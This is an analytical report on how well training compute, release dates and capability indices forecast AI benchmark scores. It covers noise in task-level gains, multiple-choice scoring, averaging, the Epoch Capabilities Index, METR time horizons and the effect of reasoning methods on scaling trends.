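Among official base models without further training, the researchers often found that one with more compute scored lower than one with less. The top scores after fine-tuning rose much more consistently with compute. Testing average scores instead of the best ones could therefore give compute-based forecasts a smaller advantage over a flat forecast, or none on some benchmarks.

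Calibration error stayed within 2 points in every test on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, but on MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many models beat the curve fitted to the earliest period. The best mathematics scores at a given level of compute kept rising, so a curve based on compute alone soon underestimated them.

The researchers then tested 2,400 more open models that weren't on the leaderboard, including new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. These models were released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves remained at or above the best scores on most benchmarks, even for models released after March 2025. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the improvement was mostly among models with a lot of compute. Scores can easily stay below a curve that is too high, so this result supports the curves as rough upper limits more than as forecasts.

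Over the full span of the data, time mattered a great deal, even on a benchmark that looked stable from quarter to quarter. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, from the start to the end of the dataset, the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of this rise may come from extra compute, since developers now train models of that size on much more text. But changes too small to notice in a single quarter can still add up to a large error over two or three years.

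In some of the other data, compute hardly helped predict scores. On an older version of the leaderboard, most benchmarks had stopped improving by the third period, and only MMLU still showed a clear relation between compute and the best scores. Among frontier models with known compute, including closed ones, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock high-school mathematics competition did not. A constant would probably have predicted scores on those tests about as well as a curve.

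### The tests compared

The studies use different measures, so their results can't be ranked by size. The flat-mean and last-score figures for the two back-tests by Pimpale and colleagues come from the rough calculations above.

| Study | Predictor | Baseline | Distance | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | Loss, inferred from parameters and tokens | None | 8 times the compute, 16 months | Comparison on a chart | Average on trend, individual categories above and below |
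| Ruan and colleagues, stronger models | Capability scores | Raw compute, model size | Up to 75 times the compute | Mean squared error | Capability scores much better than compute |
| Ruan and colleagues, preregistered | Capability scores | Raw compute | Up to 450 times the compute, 4 months | Mean squared error | Mostly accurate, and better than compute |
| Pimpale and colleagues, all models | Compute | Release date, flat mean | A few months | RMSE | 10.2 points, against 14.6 for date and 11–13 for the flat mean |
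| Pimpale and colleagues, frontier models | Date, through PC-1 | Flat mean, last score | A few months | RMSE | 8.2 points, against about 20 for the flat mean and 6–10 for the last score |
| Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Date, through Elo | Last score | 11 months | Error on each benchmark | Better than the last score on all three benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compute | Constant 0.98 quantile | Next quarter, same range of compute | Pinball loss | 0.00493, against 0.00623 for the constant |

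## Predicting single tasks and predicting averages

Forecasters can often predict a model's average score across many tasks even when they can't predict which tasks will improve most. Much of the disagreement about whether AI progress is predictable comes from confusing these two problems.

### Gains that don't repeat

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 LessWrong forum post, tested whether tasks that improve quickly keep improving quickly. The author used published scores to compare each task's gain from a small model to a medium one with its gain from the medium model to a large one. In DeepMind's Gopher series, the medium model had 7 billion parameters and the large one 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero, both across BIG-bench tasks and across MMLU subjects. Gains within the Gopher series also didn't predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla, a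 later DeepMind model. For PaLM's three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), the first gain explained 4% of the variation in the second.

This is a test of differences between tasks. A correlation of zero means that the best straight-line forecast gives every task the same gain, the average one, and that a task's own history can't improve on it. The average gain may still be easy to predict, as in this invented example:

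| Task | Gain from small to medium | Gain from medium to large |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 10 |

The correlation is zero, but the average score rises by 15 points in both steps. A forecaster who saw only the first step and predicted another 15 points for every task would miss each by 5 points. The squared errors would add up to 100, compared with 1,000 for a forecast of no change, so out-of-sample R squared would be 0.90 with the last score as the baseline.

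### Replies to the post

Many commenters blamed noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, and one commenter pointed out that the benchmark's own paper advises against drawing conclusions from single subjects. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n independent questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 questions and 1.3 points with the 1,534 questions of the largest MMLU subject. A gain is the difference between two scores, so its standard error on the 100-question subject would be about 7 points if the two errors were independent. When both models answer the same questions, part of the error cancels, and Miller's formula for paired scores gives 5 points if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Training also adds noise, since a developer who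 retrained the same model from a different random start would get somewhat different scores.

Others objected to measuring gains in percentage points. Going from 45% to 55% raises the log-odds by 0.4, and going from 85% to 95% raises them by 1.2, so equal gains in points may represent very different amounts of progress. The author redid the Gopher analysis in log-odds and still found no correlation. A commenter who rescaled the PaLM scores to a narrower range before taking log-odds got slightly more predictive power, but called it "still confusingly low".

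The small number of models is harder to fix. All sixty tasks compare the same three models, so they are a weaker sample than their number suggests. Several commenters also expected each task to follow its own sigmoid, rising at a different model size. One went through the possible cases and concluded that a positive correlation requires the medium model to be partway up the curve. That would be rare if rises are sudden, because the large Gopher model is 40 times the size of the medium one. The curves could then still be quite regular, and scores for sizes in between would reveal them.

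### What pure noise would produce

The author replied that noise can't explain a correlation of zero, because pure noise would make it negative. Suppose luck raises the medium model's score on a task by 5 points. The measured gain from the small model to the medium one is then 5 points too large, and the gain from the medium model to the large one is 5 points too small.

In symbols, let each score have an independent error with variance σ². If a task's true gain is the same in both steps, and true gains vary between tasks with variance τ², the correlation between the measured gains is

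$$r = \frac{\tau^2 - \sigma^2}{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

The −σ² in the numerator comes from the medium model's error, which enters the two gains with opposite signs.

| Real spread between tasks, relative to noise (τ/σ) | Correlation between gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

The author found the same pattern in a simulation with 60 tasks. Noise and real differences between tasks can cancel out, but the author thought this was unlikely to happen for every series of models.

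That argument is weaker than it looks, because the formula assumes that real gains vary equally in both steps. Commenters noted that Gopher models with up to about 7 billion parameters scored close to chance on MMLU, so the first gain may have been mostly noise while the second was large and real. Suppose the first gain is pure noise with σ = 5 points, and the real part of the second has a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation is then

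$$r = \frac{-25}{\sqrt{50 \times 275}} \approx -0.21$$

With MMLU's 57 subjects, chance can move a correlation by about 0.26 in either direction, so a single result can't distinguish a correlation of −0.21 from zero. At least part of the first gain was real, since the author found a significant difference between the 400-million and 7-billion-parameter models. Even a little real persistence would push the correlation closer to zero. A comparison of only the smaller Gopher models gave a negative correlation, as the noise explanation predicts.

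A cleaner test would measure the first gain on half of each task's questions and the second gain on the other half. The medium model's luck with particular questions would then no longer affect both gains, though any luck in its training still would.

The post shows that three widely spaced models are too few to predict which tasks will improve next. More data may not be enough either, since the network that Ye and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of BIG-bench results had an out-of-sample R squared of only 0.15 on the largest PaLM model.

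### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scoring makes single tasks harder to predict than pretraining loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities turn into a score:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could have written. The logarithm of this probability is the log-likelihood.
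2. Evaluators divide that probability by the total for all the listed answers, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

The researchers calculated how closely each quantity follows training compute on individual questions, using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the rank correlation with compute was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions for the log-likelihood, but on only about 40% for the correct answer's share. Accuracy followed compute even less closely. The quantities ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic the researchers checked.

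The link weakens at step 2 because the wrong answers enter the calculation. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong ones, it gets the question right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it gets the question wrong. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict how the model will distribute probability among a few specific wrong answers, which can't be worked out from a trend in the correct answer's probability. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the correct answer, didn't restore the link because that score also depends on the wrong answers.

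Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts don't "average out" over a benchmark. In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on each of 1,000 questions. On 400 of them, it puts all the remaining probability on a single wrong answer, so it scores 60%. A larger model raises the probability of every correct answer to 0.45 but puts the rest on a single wrong answer in 500 questions, so its score falls to 50%. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change this.

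Averaging removes the part of the error that differs randomly from question to question, so correlations for single questions make a whole benchmark look less predictable than it is. The probabilities that models give to wrong answers may also be partly predictable. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise together as compute increased, though the probability of incorrect answers could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct one. The researchers left open whether anyone could forecast the probabilities of incorrect answers well enough to help. Their explanation applies to tests scored from these probabilities, and doesn't cover tasks where a model has to write out a solution.

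### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie and colleagues' figure of 39%, or 18 tasks out of 46, depends on what they counted as predictable. They plotted scores against pretraining loss for each task and sorted the plots into six groups. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss, such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where y is the score and x is the validation loss or a measure derived from it. The paper gives no numerical cutoff for "close". One of the other five groups was for tasks that followed a sigmoid.

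The count is strict in treating sigmoids as failures. The team does this because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part. That is true, but a forecaster with data from the rising part can still use one. The 46 tasks also include many that the models could barely do. Gadre and colleagues, who trained the models, limited their own main analysis to 17 tasks where at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. If every model is guessing on a task, the scores will show no trend, even if larger models might do better.

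The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. Researchers compare models trained on different datasets by measuring their loss on a shared validation text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset scored higher than models trained on C4 with the same loss when the validation text came from C4. The order reversed when the validation text was computer code in 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases, and only the measured losses differed.

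Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in one team's data but followed a clean curve in the other's. The teams had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second team's data, but that team's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. A narrow range would hide a trend in compute in the same way.

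Other work is more favourable. In a 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues describe the result as "as little as 39%" of tasks, and cite evidence that pretraining loss tracks capability well when the pretraining data stay fixed. Krajewski and colleagues' power law fitted all twelve of their benchmarks, but they chose popular benchmarks and discarded scores near chance, so their result doesn't contradict the 18 out of 46.

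Models that score zero may also provide useful information. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of help with the questions and fits one curve to compute and help together. Small models that fail the original test can succeed with hints, which shows how far they are from solving it alone. The median error in predicting the largest model's unaided accuracy was 4.3 points, against 21 for a standard scaling law. The method requires testing the smaller models with hints, and published leaderboards don't include those results.

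### Single tasks against a flat mean

None of these counts compares a curve with a constant, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does. For each task, the paper fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve that predicts accuracy from loss and tested it on training runs left out of the fit. Some of these runs were repeats with a new random start, and others used different data or came from different model families, with up to 12 billion parameters. The flat forecast was each task's average accuracy in the training set. A third method, a neural network, was given only the scores from the first 20% of each new run and predicted the rest.

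The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for five of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Flat mean | Logistic curve | Network using early scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Average of all ten | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The curve beat the flat mean on every benchmark, but on BoolQ and MMLU its error was only 8% lower. If all errors shrank in proportion, the curve's R squared would be about 0.15 on those two benchmarks and 0.59 on the ten-benchmark average. These figures overstate how well the curve would forecast in practice, because the researchers gave it each model's true loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. A broken power law that was also given the true loss did slightly worse than the flat mean on MMLU. Both curves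 had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on repeats of familiar runs.

On most tasks, a run's early scores were far more informative than its loss. But they aren't available before training starts, so this method is better for deciding whether to continue a run than for planning one.

### Why averages are steadier

Suppose a forecaster predicts M tasks, and each forecast has an error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the error of the average has a standard deviation of σ/√M. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, it is instead

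$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

The table uses errors of 10 points on each task.

| Number of tasks | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 5.6 |

When tasks share errors, using more tasks cannot bring the error of the average below σ√ρ, which is 5.5 points here. Going from 16 tasks to 64 barely reduces the error.

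Gadre and colleagues predicted the average over 17 tasks much more accurately than they predicted individual tasks. For the model trained on RedPajama, the errors on four individual tasks ranged from 5% to 26% and averaged about 13%. If errors of that size were independent, averaging over 17 tasks would reduce them to about 3%, but the actual error for the 17-task average was 0.05%. Either the four listed tasks were unusually hard to predict or the errors happened to cancel almost perfectly. For the other two datasets, the errors for the average were also smaller than independent errors would produce, though by less for one of them.

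A model's errors on different questions in a benchmark are often correlated. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may miss several questions. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points if the questions were independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages. By that measure, the test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

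The most important shared errors in a compute-based forecast come from the models. If a model's compute figure is ten times too high, the forecast will be too high on nearly every benchmark. A better training method can also raise many scores at once. Averaging over benchmarks doesn't reduce these errors; only adding models from different developers can. Averaging therefore helps a lot in a controlled experiment with one training recipe, but may help less in a forecast across companies.

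Averaging can also change the shape of the curve. If one task rises at 10²² FLOP and another at 10²⁶, their average has two steps with a plateau between them. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how AI systems learn from experience in an environment, found that uneven curves for single tasks became a smooth sigmoid when averaged. Its mathematical explanation requires the tasks to rise at similar points and similar speeds. Those curves don't use training compute, but the same condition would apply to a benchmark average plotted against compute. Pooling all the tasks into one R squared, instead of averaging their scores first, can inflate it because the tasks differ in difficulty.

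### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A simple average needs every model to have taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

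C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Two models that took different benchmarks can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and the third model scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. Under the formula, that model is 10 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the harder one's, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. An old model that scores 50% on the easier benchmark is then 20 points below a new model that scores 50% on the harder one. The real calculation fits all the scores at once.

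The slope controls how much a change in capability affects the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4:

| Capability index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every model. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. The fit doesn't use training compute or release dates, so testing how well compute predicts the index isn't circular.

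As a forecast target, the index has no ceiling, is less noisy than a single benchmark, and covers many more years. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the length of tasks that models can complete, R squared was 0.85 on a randomly held-out set of models. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, and some values were negative. The longer series also makes changes of pace easier to see, including the recent speed-up reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

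Capability estimated this way appears to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope is uncertain. On the original scale, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart, the fitted slopes imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.46 units within the Llama 2 family and 0.28 within Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

### What one number hides

A forecast of the index still has to be converted into something people care about, such as a benchmark score. For a model exactly at the difficulty of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, an index forecast that is 5 points too high would make the predicted score 10 points too high on WeirdML and 24 points too high on ARC-AGI. The index values are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has an estimated index of 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6.

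The index also averages over each model's strengths and weaknesses, so a model that specialises in one field can get a low value despite being excellent at it. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability estimate implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension of ability that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

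The choice of benchmarks also matters. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Developers can also train for popular tests or publish only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but acknowledges that training for the tests can still inflate some values.

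The index could correlate highly with individual benchmarks and still miss something important. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between them, but those benchmarks are inputs to the index. They also correlate with each other at a median of 0.73. A wide range of release dates inflates such correlations, because a 2025 model outscores one from 2019 on almost any test. A flat mean is an especially weak baseline for the index because the index can keep rising without limit.

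A narrower target is more useful for a question about one dangerous ability, such as hacking. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes tests that the general index leaves out. But a model can qualify for a domain index with informative scores on only two benchmarks, so its score has much less of the averaging that makes the general index steady.

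## When training methods change the relation between compute and scores

A compute-based forecast can miss badly even with a sensible curve, exact compute figures and a close fit to every past score, because the curve describes models built with the methods of their time. When a better algorithm, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning raises scores at the same pretraining compute, later models score higher than the curve predicts. The forecaster can't detect this change from the earlier scores.

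### How a new method moves the line

Forecasters often describe a better algorithm as a compute multiplier. A method with a multiplier of k lets a model that takes C operations to train match one that used to take k × C. On a straight trend line, this gives

$$S = a + b\log_{10}(kC) = a + b\log_{10} C + b\log_{10} k$$

The slope b stays the same, and every score rises by b log₁₀ k. If the line rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a threefold multiplier (k = 3) adds 5.7 points to small and large models alike.

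Some methods help large models more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. In it, the method has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵. On the same line, the method would add 0.5 points at the small scale and 7.2 at the large one, so the slope would rise from 12 to about 13.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. A developer who tried the method only on small models would see almost no benefit.

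Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning fit this description less well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, puts them among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. They can raise scores while leaving the pretrained model as it was. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3's is 0.902. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. If the three models took similar amounts of pretraining compute, as their losses suggest, they would form a nearly vertical column on a chart of scores against compute, and no curve could fit all of them.

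### What a constant shift does to R squared

In this invented example, three early models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP score 20, 30 and 40. A line fitted to those scores predicts 50 and 60 for two later models trained with 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Those predictions would be exactly right if training methods stayed the same. The table shows the line's out-of-sample R squared if a new method raises both later scores by the same amount.

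| Shift (points) | Later scores | Against the training mean (30) | Against the last score (40) | Against the test mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 55, 65 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 65, 75 | 0.86 | 0.76 | −8.00 |
| 30 | 80, 90 | 0.70 | 0.56 | −35.00 |

An upward shift in scores lowers the line's R squared against every reference, but it can't make R squared negative against the training mean or the last score. Both of those forecasts lie below the line's predictions, so their errors are larger than the line's. If a downward shift instead left both later models 15 points below the line, the line's R squared against the training mean would be −0.80.

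New methods mostly raise scores, so a compute trend can keep beating a flat mean of earlier scores long after the relation between compute and scores has changed. R squared measured against the test mean is much more sensitive to the change, because that mean rises with the later scores. In this example, any shift of more than 5 points makes this R squared negative.

### Adding release date

A forecaster can allow for steady improvement in methods by adding the release date t as a second predictor:

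$$S = a + b\log_{10} C + c\,t$$

Here c is the yearly gain at constant compute. Suppose two models from year 0, trained with 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, score 20 and 30. Two models from year 1, trained with 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, score 36 and 46. The equation fits all four exactly, with 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and 6 points a year. A line fitted to compute alone rises 13 points per tenfold increase, because its slope includes some of the progress that came from better methods.

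The forecaster then predicts scores for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in year 2 and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in year 3. The predictions are 59 and 72 using compute alone, and 62 and 78 using both compute and date. How accurate each pair is depends on how fast training methods improve after year 1.

| Later gain from methods | Actual scores | R squared against the last score, compute only | Same, compute and date |
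|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year, as before | 62, 78 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 12 points a year | 68, 90 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| None | 56, 66 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Including the date makes the forecast exact only if methods keep improving at the same pace. If they improve faster, the date still helps, but the error grows over time. If they improve by less than 4.5 points a year, the forecast would have been better without the date.

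### Epoch AI's test of acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether progress had kept a steady pace, using four measures of capability. One was the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

| Measure | First training data end in | Sign of acceleration |
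|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Strong |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong |
| Index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | None |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, all based on release date rather than compute. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The six in between were a line with one possible break, four smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The team tested the curves on an expanding window, adding one observation at a time, and compared them mainly by their RMSE over the next six months, a horizon it had chosen in advance.

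A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, predicted best across the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't establish the exact rate. Epoch AI checked whether dropping observations changed which curve predicted best, but doesn't treat this check as a formal statistical test.

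WeirdML V2's rules may explain why it shows no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Mathematics was also where Zhang and colleagues' compute-based boundaries went out of date fastest.

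The test used held-out data, but the curves were chosen with hindsight. Nobody would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, because OpenAI didn't release the first one, o1-preview, until that September. The results are therefore evidence about how to extend the trend once a new method exists, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted its arrival. The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. In an analysis that looks for a single break, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024.

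Later models give a rough check on the faster line. In data from Epoch AI, the record on the index rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. A straight line through the nine record scores in that period, all from reasoning models, rises about 13 points a year and predicts 167 for mid-November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out that month, scores 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, which isn't identical to Epoch's but differs from it by only two points for o3. The line was too low by about 9.5 points, and a forecast that simply repeated the March 2026 record was too low by about 18. The line's R squared relative to that flat forecast is therefore about 0.72.

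### METR's time horizons and the sigmoid

METR's original study, published in 2025, found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. The method models the probability p that a model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. METR then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, with an in-sample R squared of 0.98.

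Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the same data supported a plateau equally well. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's in-sample mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

A sigmoid that starts from zero reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one implies a maximum of twice the June 2025 horizon. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, so even if they had doubled by June, the ceiling would be only about four hours. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

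| Forecast from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| Sigmoid, at its ceiling | About 4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | About 7 hours |
| METR's measurement | Up to 27 hours |

The sigmoid had one-twelfth of the exponential's squared error on past models but made the worse forecast. Part of the reason is that Ge and colleagues squared errors in the horizon itself, so missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts as much as missing a 12-minute horizon completely. The few most recent models therefore determined the shape of the curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to errors of the same proportion. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their fit was in-sample and said they didn't mean it as a rigorous forecast.

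Their second model is more relevant to changes in training methods. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, h_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \gamma_2\, h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last one, then flattens. Under this model, an exponential trend lasts only as long as developers keep finding new methods, and a forecaster can't determine from past scores whether they will. A release-date term in a compute trend also depends on the assumption that they will.

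The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then fell below it, so it was also far too low by November. But four months is a short time to see a plateau, so this miss is weaker evidence against the model's general shape than the 27-hour result is against the single sigmoid.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure is no evidence that the slowdown has begun.

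These comparisons are approximate because METR has changed its tasks. The January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times under the old tasks. METR added harder tasks again for the November report. These differences could explain some of the roughly fourfold gap between 7 hours and 27, but probably not all of it.

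The fast trend also applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who adds 2026's coding gains to a trend for tasks like these would probably overestimate progress.

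### Different companies, different breaks

A trend through the best scores can change pace just because a different company takes the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, separates the Epoch Capabilities Index by developer. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, then overtook the others and set the overall trend.

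Forecasts of Anthropic's progress depend on why it has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the speed-up, in which case the pace could rise further as the models improve. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. That would be closer to a one-off change in slope, and a straight line fitted after the break should stay accurate for a while.

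Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public scores are still too sparse to distinguish the explanations. Either way, a release-date term that assumes a constant yearly gain can't represent either company's change of pace.

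### How much credit compute deserves

In Mertens and colleagues' regression, compute accounted for 80–90% of frontier performance in models released up to March 2025. By contrast, Kaplan wrote in December 2026, according to 机器之心, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run.

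The difference in period explains much of this. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best released model rose from 140.5 in February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 179.4 in September 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2), a gain of 39 points. The slopes that Ho and colleagues found within two Llama families imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 6 to 11 points on the current scale. If Anthropic's training compute grew 4.3-fold a year, the average for notable models, it would have grown about tenfold in those 19 months and added about 6 to 11 of the 39 points. To get all 39 from compute, Anthropic would have needed a training run at least 4,000 times as large. The Llama slopes may not apply to Claude, but they would have to be several times too low for compute alone to account for the gain.

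Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their data end just as this period begins. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that relied on a larger pretraining run, scored 10 points higher on the index than GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, also from early 2025, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. A dataset that includes GPT-4.5 but excludes o3 will make compute look like the main source of progress.

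The two claims are also about different things. Mertens and colleagues divided up a model's total estimated performance, much of which older models already had, while Kaplan was writing about growth. Kaplan's figure also covers single training runs. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An algorithmic gain may therefore come from compute that isn't counted in the final model's training figure.

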